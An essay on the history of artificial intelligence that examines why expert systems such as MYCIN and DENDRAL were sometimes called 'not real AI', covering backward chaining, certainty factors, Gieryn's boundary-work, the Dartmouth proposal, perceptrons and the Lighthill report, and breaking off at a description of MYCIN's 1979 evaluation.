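# Why expert systems were called "not real AI", and how the boundary of artificial intelligence was drawn

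## What expert systems were and what "not AI" could mean

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice or makes decisions in a narrow field by applying knowledge taken from human specialists, usually in the form of if-then rules. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) at Stanford University built some of the earliest examples in the 1960s and 1970s, for chemistry and medicine. In the 1980s, expert systems became the first products of AI research to sell widely to businesses. From the mid-1980s, many people preferred the broader term "knowledge-based system", which covers any program that stores explicit knowledge separately from the code that draws inferences from it.

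*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes a wave of startups that sold tools, services and special-purpose computers during the expert systems boom. The most famous success was XCON, which turned customers' computer orders into manufacturing configurations at the Digital Equipment Corporation. The company credited XCON and a related system with savings of more than $40 million a year. By the late 1980s, the phrase "expert system" appeared in print about as often as "artificial intelligence".

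Yet at the 1984 annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Roger Schank of Yale University said that the software AI companies were selling was derivative work that "shouldn't be confused with AI" (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, *The Dark Ages of AI*, 1985). John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed XCON, replied that he saw no sharp boundaries. (Drew McDermott of Yale, who opened the session, is a different person.) Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work, continued to defend expert systems as AI for the rest of his career. Leading researchers thus disagreed over whether the field's best-selling product belonged to it. To judge that disagreement, we need to know what was inside the programs and consider what kind of statement "that is not AI" is.

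### How MYCIN reached its advice

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called the term "expert system" a pun because such a program is expert in some existing human art and also plays the part of the expert whom one consults. In his March 1984 *Foreword* to the Stanford group's collected papers, he complained that people were already stretching the term to cover any applied program with a vague connection to AI, because the label had become an advantage. He considered MYCIN a pure case of the original meaning, and it is the best program to examine closely.

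MYCIN was a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on infections. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe described it in 1975 as a consultant on antibiotic therapy for bacteremia (bacteria in the blood). The group later added meningitis. A physician sat at a terminal and answered questions about a patient, and the program printed a list of likely organisms and a recommended treatment.

The knowledge base held the medical content: about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, with some tables of fixed facts, such as which sites in the body are normally sterile. A separate general program, the inference engine, applied the rules to the facts of the case. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives an English translation of one rule, which is roughly that if the organism stains gram-positive, is a coccus (a sphere), and grows in chains, then the program concludes with strength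 0.7 that it is a streptococcus.

The engine linked the rules during the consultation, not in advance, and worked backward from a "goal rule". Under this rule, if the patient has an organism that requires treatment, the program should draw up and rank possible therapies. To test that condition, the engine searched for rules whose conclusions bore on it, and found one under which an organism associated with significant disease requires therapy. The engine then had to determine whether this organism was significant. Five more rules could help establish that, including one under which an organism from a normally sterile site is probably significant. No rule could be used to infer the site of a culture, so the program printed a question for the physician.

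This procedure is called backward chaining. The engine works back from a conclusion to the rules that could establish it, then to the conditions of those rules, until it reaches facts the user can supply. Introductions usually describe it as starting with a hypothesis, such as that the organism is a streptococcus. MYCIN's version was a little broader. It started with a question, such as what the organism was, and tried every relevant rule, so it could keep several rival answers with different degrees of support.

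Two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, did most of this work. MONITOR checked the conditions of a rule in order and dropped the rule as soon as one failed, so the physician did not have to answer questions about the rest. FINDOUT obtained any value that MONITOR needed but did not have. For a laboratory result, it asked the physician first and used rules only if the physician did not know, but for a matter of judgment, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it tried the rules first. Each procedure could call the other, and trying to apply a single goal rule produced the entire consultation. The choice among candidate drugs was a partial exception because it used a separate algorithm, which Shortliffe described as complex and somewhat arbitrary.

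This involves little search. Earlier AI programs had searched through large numbers of possible moves, proofs or chemical structures, and many researchers thought a program's intelligence lay in how cleverly it searched. Newell observed that MYCIN's search was limited enough that one could ignore it and view the program purely as a body of knowledge. People who thought AI was about powerful methods of reasoning would therefore find little of it in MYCIN, but those who had concluded, as much of the field did during the 1970s, that intelligence depends on having a great deal of knowledge would find plenty.

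### A worked calculation

The number attached to the streptococcus rule is a certainty factor, a measure of belief in a conclusion that runs from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain). Zero means there is no evidence, or that the evidence for and against the conclusion is balanced.

Suppose that the physician reports the gram-positive stain without qualification, is fairly sure of the spherical shape, and is slightly surer that the organism grows in chains. MYCIN accepted whole numbers from −10 to 10 after an answer and divided them by ten, so an 8 and a 9 would do. The three conditions now hold with certainty 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9. The engine takes the lowest of them as its belief in the conditions as a whole, and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

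0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Now let a second rule also point to streptococcus. Its own strength is 0.5, say, and its weakest condition stands at 0.8, so that it contributes 0.4. For two positive values X and Y the engine computes X + Y × (1 − X):

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736

The first rule's support falls 0.44 short of certainty, and the second rule closes four tenths of that gap. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same answer, which is convenient because the system's developers kept adding rules in no particular order.

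Contrary evidence was harder to handle. The program originally combined the support for a conclusion into one number and the support against it into another, then subtracted the second from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the same Stanford collection, shows how a single opposing rule could then cancel all the others. Eight or nine rules of moderate strength might bring a conclusion to about 0.999, but one opposing rule at 0.8 would pull it down to 0.199, and the engine treated any condition at 0.2 or lower as false. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two magnitudes, which leaves that conclusion at 0.99. In the streptococcus case, an opposing rule worth 0.4 would bring 0.736 down to (0.736 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.56, compared with 0.336 under the old scheme. The conclusion stood at 0.56 before the second rule, so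 equal evidence for and against now cancels out.

MYCIN's builders started from probability theory, and the arithmetic resembles it, but they stopped treating certainty factors as purely probabilistic. A certainty factor could combine how far the evidence raised the odds, how dangerous it would be to miss the disease, and how unsure the rule's writer was. The rule for burned patients, for example, gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The combined value also rises quickly as rules are added. Ten rules at 0.3 each yield 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, even if all ten rest on the same underlying fact. The builders knew of these weaknesses by 1976 but kept the scheme, largely because the program's advice was good. *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article on the method, records that it became the standard way of handling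 uncertainty in rule-based systems.

Patrick Suppes, a professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the group to say whether it was modeling how expert physicians do think or how they ought to think. The group said it was doing neither and wanted a program that reached good decisions and that physicians could follow. A researcher for whom AI meant the study of the mind could take that answer as an admission that the work was not AI.

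### How the program explained itself

Physicians and the experts who supplied the rules could also inspect the reasoning. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print part of a consultation in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital. Instead of answering, the user types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply. The organism's stain, shape and oxygen needs are already established, and according to this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in the hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. If the user types WHY again, the program prints the next rule up the chain, which would use the family to identify the organism. The command HOW works in the other direction. When the user asks how the program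 established the stain, the program refers back to the user's answer to question 11.

The program produced its explanations by a simple method. As it ran, it stored a tree of its goals and noted which rules had succeeded or failed under each. The rules were built from a library of about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a readable sentence. To explain itself, it translated part of the tree into English. The result accurately described what the program had done, which is more than many kinds of software can offer, but it did not explain disease. A physician who wanted to know *why* infections caught in the hospital tend to involve different organisms would not find the reason in the rule.

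### Shells and knowledge engineering

Because the medical knowledge was in the rules, the Stanford group could remove them and keep the inference engine and its supporting tools. The result, EMYCIN, could be given rules from another field. Products of this kind came to be called shells, and customers supplied the expertise. EXPERT, which grew out of another medical program, CASNET, was similar. More elaborate toolkits followed. *The State of the Art* (Johnson, 1984) describes one named ART, which its makers sold as an aid for designing expert systems in fields from financial planning to circuit design.

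Knowledge engineering is the work of filling a shell with the knowledge it needs to be useful. According to Communications of the ACM, the knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, drafted rules, loaded them into an engine such as EMYCIN and ran test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced it back through the chain of rules to its source and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a high-functioning professional.

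The MYCIN papers show how specific this work could be. One expert told the group that he would ask about a certain kind of skin lesion only if he already suspected *Pseudomonas*, but that finding the lesion would then make him more confident. A rule for this has the organism's identity in both its conditions and its conclusion, so a simple backward-chaining engine would get stuck in a loop. Shortliffe had the engine hold such rules back until it had tried all the others. The engine also asked questions in whatever order the rules required, and physicians became annoyed when the basic ones did not come first. So the designers had it ask certain questions at the start of each new topic, even if no rule needed the answers yet.

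Because expert systems separated the engine from the rules, it was hard to say which part was the AI. One answer was the engine, which Schank, in *Where's the AI*, called the "inference engine view of AI" and attributed to the people behind MYCIN, DENDRAL (Stanford's earlier program for chemistry) and PROSPECTOR (a geological system). But the engine was the simple part, and once it was on sale, buyers didn't need to understand it. An insurance company that bought a shell and wrote two hundred rules about claims had done no AI research. Whether it was still running an AI program is a separate question, and people who argued about expert systems often conflated the two.

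### Boundary-work

Arguments over what belongs to a science are common enough that sociologists study them. In 1983, a year before the conference at which Schank spoke, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn published *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. He studied how scientists publicly separate science from other activities, whereas philosophers had long looked for a test that would separate them. Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists credit their own field with selected qualities and deny those qualities to some other activity, which gains them authority, resources or independence.

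Gieryn described three forms. Scientists may expel rivals who claim the same title, as anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh did with the phrenologists, who read character from the shape of the skull. They may expand into another profession's territory. Or they may protect their independence, often by blaming an unwelcome result on something outside science. His example of protection came from 1982, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued that open scientific communication had contributed little to Soviet military strength, while the government was considering controls on what scientists could publish.

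His most instructive case is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who campaigned for the public standing of science. Tyndall stressed that science was useful when he compared it with religion, but that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with the work of engineers and mechanics. Both descriptions were partly true, and he chose whichever suited the comparison. AI researchers may have done the same, since they also had two kinds of rival, philosophers and software companies.

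Calling a claim boundary-work does not accuse anyone of bad faith. Whether a line protects someone's grant does not settle whether it is in the right place, so the interests behind a claim and its merits need separate examination.

### Exclusion, renaming and reclassification

Gieryn's idea fits some uses of "not AI" much better than others, because the phrase can describe at least three different acts.

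Exclusion means saying that someone else's work is not AI. Schank's remark about the companies' software is an example, and it is boundary-work in the full sense. The motive may be scientific conviction, competition for students and money, or fear of sharing the blame when products disappoint. Evidence of an exclusion must include a named speaker, a definite target and the actual words. Calling expert systems "bad AI" or "overpriced" is a complaint that doesn't place them outside the field.

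Renaming means dropping the label from one's own work. At that same 1984 session, a man from a large company said that his group was already moving from "expert systems" toward "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI". His reason was to manage expectations. He was not making a claim about the nature of intelligence, and his group's programs did not change when the name did. The evidence for renaming is therefore that the same people or methods continue under a different name. Communications of the ACM notes that in the 1980s promoters often offered "expert systems" as a less controversial brand than artificial intelligence, so other people had used the label this man was leaving behind as a safer alternative to "AI".

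Reclassification means no longer counting a problem or method as AI after someone has solved it or it has become routine. The so-called AI effect is the claim that people reclassify things this way once a machine can do them. This can happen without anyone intending or announcing it, as a topic gradually disappears from textbooks and conferences, so one speaker's opinion proves little. Showing that reclassification happened requires a record that the field counted the problem or method as AI before the success and stopped doing so afterward.

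A possible example is MACSYMA, a program for symbolic mathematics that grew out of a 1967 dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Newell traced the whole emphasis on expertise in AI systems to that dissertation, and people often listed MACSYMA among the early expert systems, but its makers considered it part of mathematics, not AI. This is reclassification if AI researchers had treated symbolic integration as their problem until MACSYMA handled it well, but it is closer to renaming if the makers simply preferred to associate with mathematicians. Newell himself thought MACSYMA had never been an AI system in any central way, which would mean its classification had not changed.

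## 1955 to 1979: the name and what it first left out

It is hard to settle whether MACSYMA was ever AI, partly because the founders of the field disagreed from the start about what to call it and what it included. John McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in August 1955 in a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer studying the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy's co-signatories were Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded information theory.

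The 1955 Dartmouth proposal listed seven topics, including programming a computer to use language, machines that improve themselves, and forming abstractions from sensory data. Another was "neuron nets", networks of simulated nerve cells, on which Minsky and Rochester had both worked. The proposal did not include collecting the knowledge of human specialists, as the builders of expert systems later did.

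### Why McCarthy chose the name

McCarthy later gave two reasons for the name, each meant to separate the project from a neighboring subject. The first was to distinguish it from automata theory, the mathematics of abstract machines. He and Shannon had been editing a book of papers, and Shannon, who wanted a modest title, ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. They called it *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy thought many of the papers they received were pedestrian. He recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that when he had to name the summer project, he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast".

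The second was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, whose leading figure was Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). McCarthy wrote in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay collection about the field, that the cyberneticists' concentration on analog feedback had seemed misguided. He also did not want to accept Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him.

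Thomas Haigh adds a third motive, money. In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, he describes AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. The circumstances fit, since the name first appeared in a grant application. The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500, half of what McCarthy remembered requesting. McCarthy, writing three decades later without consulting documents, did not say that he chose the name to please a funder. He did say that it helped afterward, when he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958 and were met with enthusiasm rather than puzzlement. In *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi (2025) looked for a more nefarious motive behind the term and found only ordinary academic marketing and territorial marking.

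Several people at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting disliked the name. Artzi quotes the historian Margaret Boden, who lists the rival suggestions as cybernetics, automata studies, machine intelligence and "complex information processing". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon chose the last, and for some years they used it instead of AI to describe their work. With the programmer J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in formal logic. McCarthy recalled that only they and Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had a program that learned to play checkers, came to the meeting with results from working programs.

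### Which programs counted

In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, who wrote the first popular book on computers, treated every computer as a thinking machine because it handled information and controlled the order of its own operations. Haigh describes Simon as more selective, counting a computer as thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it solved a differential equation numerically or processed a payroll. AI researchers came to define their task as programming computers to do whatever people did well and computers did badly. Haigh points out the awkward consequence that the field shrinks every time conventional methods improve.

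The boundary of AI did not always follow differences in method, either. In 1968 a team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) published A*, a procedure for finding a short route, while working on a robot, and its three inventors became prominent in AI. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier devised a closely related procedure with no connection to AI. Operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources, also overlapped with AI in using search and optimization. Shaw told an interviewer that he had seen AI as a way to go beyond the limits of operations research, and Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, quotes Simon's recollection that the two fields separated after about 1960. Affiliation and habit seem to explain these cases better than any theory of intelligence.

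### What Minsky and Papert proved

Neural networks were the largest part of the 1955 proposal that later disappeared from mainstream AI. Their best-known champion was Frank Rosenblatt, whose Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s used a 400-pixel camera and 512 weights to drive eight outputs. Training adjusted the weights until the outputs matched a set of examples. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Rosenblatt was initially as prominent as McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do.

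The simplest case needs only two inputs, each 0 or 1. A perceptron multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. Suppose that it should fire when exactly one input is on. Then four conditions must hold:

- Neither input on: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first on: w₁ > t
- Only the second on: w₂ > t
- Both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The second and third conditions together give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. So no choice of weights works, however long the training lasts.

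Minsky and Papert's theorems covered more powerful machines. They let the perceptron compute any number of yes-or-no features of a picture made of n black or white points before taking the weighted vote, then asked how many points the largest feature had to depend on. To tell whether the number of black points is odd, a perceptron needs at least one feature that depends on all n points. In outline, the proof averages the vote over every rearrangement of the points, which produces a polynomial in the number of black points. Its degree cannot exceed the number of points in the largest feature. The polynomial has to change sign between 0 and 1 black points, again between 1 and 2, and so on up to n, and a polynomial of degree below n cannot change sign n times. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, a perceptron needs features whose size grows without limit as the picture gets larger.

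These results hold for machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A second layer solves the two-input problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third fires when the first unit is on and the second is off. Networks with more layers were hard to train because it was unclear which of the many weights along a path had caused a mistake. The theorems gave good reason to doubt Rosenblatt's machine, but they did not show that neural networks in general were hopeless. The book was also not the only cause of the decline. Haigh cites an analysis of citations in which work on neural networks was more prominent through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, which suggests that interest had begun to shift before 1969.

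### A few laboratories and their textbooks

James Fleck's *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (1982) traced the history of AI's research institutions and their government support. McCarthy reviewed a later reprint and disputed details of its American history, such as its description of the Dartmouth project as a summer school. But he agreed that the American pioneers had met early, formed lasting research groups and become the authorities in the field, and said it was hard to see how it could have been otherwise. He also wanted a fuller history to cover the "also-rans" whose ideas had not been accepted and who had dropped out.

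Early AI research was highly concentrated in a few people and laboratories. McCarthy and Minsky founded the MIT laboratory, McCarthy then founded Stanford's, and Newell and Simon built up Carnegie Mellon. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford, and it awarded the money without formal competitive review. McCarthy thought this independence from the wider scientific establishment had helped AI, which would have grown much more slowly if its researchers had had to persuade committees of physicists and biologists. The arrangement also let very few people decide what counted as a promising approach. At the field's international conference in 1977, at least six of the nine invited papers came from McCarthy, Minsky, Simon, two of Simon's former students, and a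 student of one of those two.

The same laboratories supplied the textbooks. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, identified seven published between 1971 and 1977. All eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky. Patrick Winston, who directed the MIT laboratory, wrote the most widely adopted one in 1977 and did not mention neural networks in it, although he specialized in learning and vision. Elaine Rich, a Carnegie Mellon graduate, gave them two sentences in her 1983 textbook, where she wrote of attempts to start from a random network that "none of them have met with any degree of success". An instructor at a less prominent university who taught from these books would have presented the field as symbolic AI, meaning explicit symbols, rules and logic.

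Pattern recognition is a less clear case. The 1955 proposal did not use the term, but Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman gave the subject a section in *Computers and Thought* (1963), a collection that many early courses drew on. One of Haigh's seven textbooks, by Richard Duda and Peter Hart of SRI, was also about it. AI researchers thus kept pattern recognition as a task but mostly abandoned one way of doing it.

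Many of the people who worked on that task had never considered themselves part of AI. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whose research Haigh summarizes, argues that pattern recognition had always defined a largely separate community, much of it in engineering schools, and that many researchers of the 1950s and 1960s identified with pattern recognition or machine learning. Newell noticed the same division. He wrote that those who favored continuous systems, his term for the neural network approach, had ended up in electrical engineering departments, while "the AI folk" went to computer science. He was already using the name for only one side. "Exclusion" is a fair description of what happened to Rosenblatt's approach, which the proposal had included by name, but it is too strong for engineers who had their own field and wanted no other. Work on neural networks continued outside mainstream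 AI and was called AI again decades later.

### Lighthill's three categories

Around 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of AI. Haigh writes that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding, and the council published his survey with several replies as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973).

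Lighthill sorted the work by its purpose. Category A was advanced automation, in which machines replace people at particular tasks. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. The B in category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", by which he meant devices and programs that mimic human abilities in a small artificial world without doing a useful job.

He thought that A belonged with control engineering and C with psychology and neurobiology, so AI was a single field only if B connected them. He judged that it did not, and his main technical reason was the "combinatorial explosion". A program with n choices at each of r steps has nʳ paths to consider, so ten choices at each of ten steps give ten billion paths. In his view, programs avoided this only when their writers supplied detailed human knowledge of the problem, in which case the intelligence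 was the writers' own. He predicted a "fission" over the next twenty-five years, in which the successful parts of AI would join their fields of application and B would lose prestige and then funding.

This argument depended largely on how Lighthill sorted research into the categories. He expected practical robots to move into A and robots that were useful as models of human thinking to move into C, which left only the failures in B. He treated SHRDLU, the most admired program of the day, in the same way. Terry Winograd's program at MIT could hold a typed conversation about blocks on a table. Many researchers thought it had revived the prospects of a unified AI, but Lighthill credited its main contribution to the psychology of language, in category C.

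Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, accepted the three categories but said that B should stand for "basic research", which aimed to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behavior, regardless of whether they are economical or whether brains use them. He credited SHRDLU to B because Winograd had relied on programming languages and techniques that B researchers had developed over ten years. He answered the complaint that people had supplied the programs' knowledge by saying that one purpose of B was to learn how to express knowledge so that a program can use it. McCarthy objected that Lighthill's definition of the field left out its researchers' own goals.

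Lighthill praised DENDRAL, Stanford's expert system for working out chemical structures, as an excellent example of category A, and attributed its success to the detailed chemistry its builders had put in. Sutherland did not discuss DENDRAL, but he wrote that someone automating a task must look for the cheapest solution, which may be "intellectually rather dull", and that landing an aircraft automatically takes only a "totally unintelligent system". AI's best-known British critic and one of its defenders therefore agreed, a decade before the expert systems boom, that useful applied programs were not central to AI. Feigenbaum, who led the DENDRAL work, concluded instead that knowledge was the main source of a program's intelligence.

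### Symbolic algebra moves out

One part of AI, symbolic algebra, was already separating in roughly the way Lighthill predicted. Symbolic algebra programs work with formulas instead of numbers. Given x cos x, for example, such a program can find the integral x sin x + cos x. In 1961 James Slagle, a doctoral student at MIT, completed SAINT, a program that solved integration problems from freshman calculus by searching through possible transformations of each problem. Feigenbaum and Feldman reprinted Slagle's account of it in *Computers and Thought*, so the leading teachers of AI then counted symbolic integration as an AI problem.

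MACSYMA grew out of Joel Moses's 1967 MIT dissertation. The dissertation's program searched much less than Slagle's because it classified each integral by its form and then applied a suitable method. In 1969 the mathematician Robert Risch published a procedure for deciding whether certain integrals can be written in terms of familiar functions. Computer integration had begun with educated guessing and was becoming a branch of mathematics with its own theorems. In 1972 Lighthill called the existing algebra programs "very effective" and said that the aims of category A lay well beyond them.

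Garson O'Toole (2024) says in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that this success led to the field's reclassification as part of the design and analysis of algorithms. O'Toole does not document the change, but Slagle's place in the 1963 collection and Lighthill's remark nine years later provide some evidence of the field's status before and after it. That evidence also helps explain Newell's opinion that MACSYMA had never been an AI system in any central way. He could be right even though symbolic integration had been an AI problem, because it was already ceasing to be one when MACSYMA's developers were building the system.

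People in the field had begun to notice the pattern. O'Toole found that Michie credited Bertram Raphael, a co-inventor of A*, with defining AI in 1971 as a label for problems that computers could not yet solve well.

### Whether there was a winter in the 1970s

In many histories, the Lighthill report has a much larger effect. In these accounts, it ended most British support for AI and led funders elsewhere to scrutinize the field more closely, and the first "AI winter" lasted from 1974 to 1980. In the United States, Congress restricted ARPA in 1973 to funding work with a direct military purpose, and ARPA attached more conditions to its grants to AI laboratories.

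Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in *Communications of the ACM*. SIGART was the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for American computer scientists. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, when the supposed winter should have been at its worst, it had 3,500, or one in every eleven ACM members. The ACM's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print during the 1970s. Haigh suspects that the older story reflects the experience of a few famous laboratories, which were hit hardest by any cut in military funding and whose members wrote the memoirs.

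Membership measures interest, not funding, and Haigh calls his figures a first step. They are strong evidence against a general collapse, but a loss of grants at MIT or Stanford would not show up in them. Britain did have something like a winter. An introduction to the online edition of the Lighthill report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The next major British effort grew out of a 1982 meeting on what its organizers called "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems".

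The growth also changed who belonged to the field. A few years after 1978, SIGART's bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and scattered researchers and developers in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. In 1979 the community founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence because SIGART needed the ACM's approval for its budgets and publications. Five years later, companies were crowding into the association's annual conference, where Schank made his remark about their software.

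## 1965 to 1986: the case that expert systems were AI

The software on sale at the 1984 conference descended from DENDRAL, whose place in AI had been in question from the start. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Herbert Simon, began work on it at Stanford in 1965 with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The program worked out chemical structures, and Lighthill later praised it as automation. Feigenbaum recalled in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that the standard question about it in 1967 was "It sounds like good chemistry, but what does it have to do with AI?" He gave his full answer at the field's international conference in 1977, where he argued that the chemistry was what made the program perform intelligently.

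### How chemistry replaced search in DENDRAL

A mass spectrometer breaks the molecules of a compound into charged fragments and records their masses. A chemist who knows the compound's formula uses those masses to work out how the atoms are joined. The formula alone leaves too many possibilities. 10 carbon atoms and 22 hydrogens can form 75 molecules, and 20 carbons and 42 hydrogens can form 366,319.

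Lederberg had devised a procedure for listing every structure that fits a formula. A general-purpose program could work through the list, predict each structure's spectrum and compare it with the measured one. AI researchers call this method "generate and test", and it runs into Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. DENDRAL's builders avoided most of the work by giving the program chemists' rules for reading a spectrum, which it applied before generating any structures.

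One rule recognized ketones. A ketone has a carbon–oxygen pair, with a mass of 28, between two groups of atoms. If those groups have masses a and b, the molecule has mass M = a + b + 28. It tends to break on one side of the pair or the other, producing fragments of mass a + 28 and b + 28, which add up to M + 28. So the program looked for two peaks in the spectrum with that sum, and for strong peaks 28 units below each of them.

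For example, a compound with the formula C₈H₁₆O has a mass of 128. Peaks at 57 and 99 fit the rule, because 57 + 99 = 156 = 128 + 28. The lower peaks should then be at 29 and 71, the masses of a group with two carbon atoms and a group with five. The smaller group has one possible arrangement and the larger has eight, so the program needs to consider eight structures instead of the many hundreds the formula allows.

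DENDRAL still searched, but the chemists' rules determined where it looked. Lighthill credited the intelligence in such programs to the people who wrote them, but Feigenbaum thought the design showed that intelligence consists mostly of knowledge.

### Feigenbaum's argument

His argument began with the weakness of general methods. In an earlier report on DENDRAL, Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and Lederberg had written that general problem-solvers were "too weak to be used as the basis for building high-performance systems". Part of their evidence was that even people, the best general problem-solvers known, reason in a weak and shallow way outside their specialties. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra or mass spectra.

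Feigenbaum inferred from this and from his laboratory's experience that a program's power came mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from its method of inference. Programs had to be knowledge-rich, "even if they are methods-poor". He offered this as a hypothesis that the work so far supported.

Most of this knowledge was not in textbooks, because it consisted of good guesses and good practice. Experts could not just recite it, because they knew more than they realized. It came out when someone else took them through many specific cases. Acquiring knowledge was therefore a research problem, along with representing it and using it to build and explain a line of reasoning. The name for this work came out of AI. McCarthy had been calling AI "applied epistemology", after the philosophical study of knowledge. Donald Michie told Feigenbaum in 1968 that DENDRAL was "epistemological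 engineering", and Feigenbaum shortened this to "knowledge engineering".

Finally, Feigenbaum placed all uses of computers on a spectrum from "HOW", where the user spells out every step, to "WHAT", where the user states a goal, perhaps vaguely, and the program uses its knowledge of the user's world to work out the steps. He considered programs near the WHAT end to be the long-range goal of AI research. By this definition, a consultation program for physicians clearly belonged to the field. Building one also advanced the field, because the knowledge engineer had to invent a new tool whenever the existing ones failed.

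Feigenbaum's argument depends heavily on his definition of AI. He acknowledged that some researchers saw AI as "theoretical psychology", an attempt to model human thought, but he set their aims aside, remarking that far more researchers wanted to build intelligent programs. His argument gives someone who wants a theory of the mind little reason to count an expert system as AI. But it is a strong reply to anyone who agrees that AI is about building capable programs and objects only that the knowledge came from people.

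Researchers outside Stanford also came to emphasize knowledge. Feigenbaum quoted Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert of MIT, who wrote in 1977 that the fundamental problem was now how to represent large amounts of knowledge so that programs could use it, rather than how to identify a few powerful techniques. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, quoted in Communications of the ACM, called the finding that intelligence requires knowledge one of the few firm results of AI's first twenty years. But the MIT researchers were often thinking of the everyday knowledge needed to follow a simple conversation. Someone could agree with Feigenbaum about knowledge in general and still doubt that a few hundred rules about one specialty were significant. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in the 1980s, tried to supply the everyday knowledge.

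Feigenbaum's newest evidence was PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. His group gave MYCIN's inference engine 55 rules about lung disease, drawn from one specialist and 100 cases. On 150 further cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with an expert's about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a small difference in severity counted as agreement. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. Since the engine was unchanged, the new competence must have come from the rules. This supports the hypothesis well, at least for diagnosis, which MYCIN's engine already suited.

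Feigenbaum still defended the approach in *AI* (2018), a series of discussions that the Computer History Museum recorded with veterans of the industry. He said that modern systems that learn from data collect "gold dust" from 100,000 labeled examples, whereas his group had wanted a "gold bar", the expert's judgment already packaged as rules. Peter Friedland, another Stanford veteran, added that a couple of hundred cases had been enough for the lung program only because each came with the doctor's reasons for the diagnosis.

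### MYCIN against Stanford's physicians

MYCIN provided the most careful test of whether such a program could match experts. An early evaluation, on blood infections, had been hard to interpret because the judges could tell which advice came from the computer and disagreed about the right treatment. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues hid the source of the advice. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten past patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. The cases were all difficult and included bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections.

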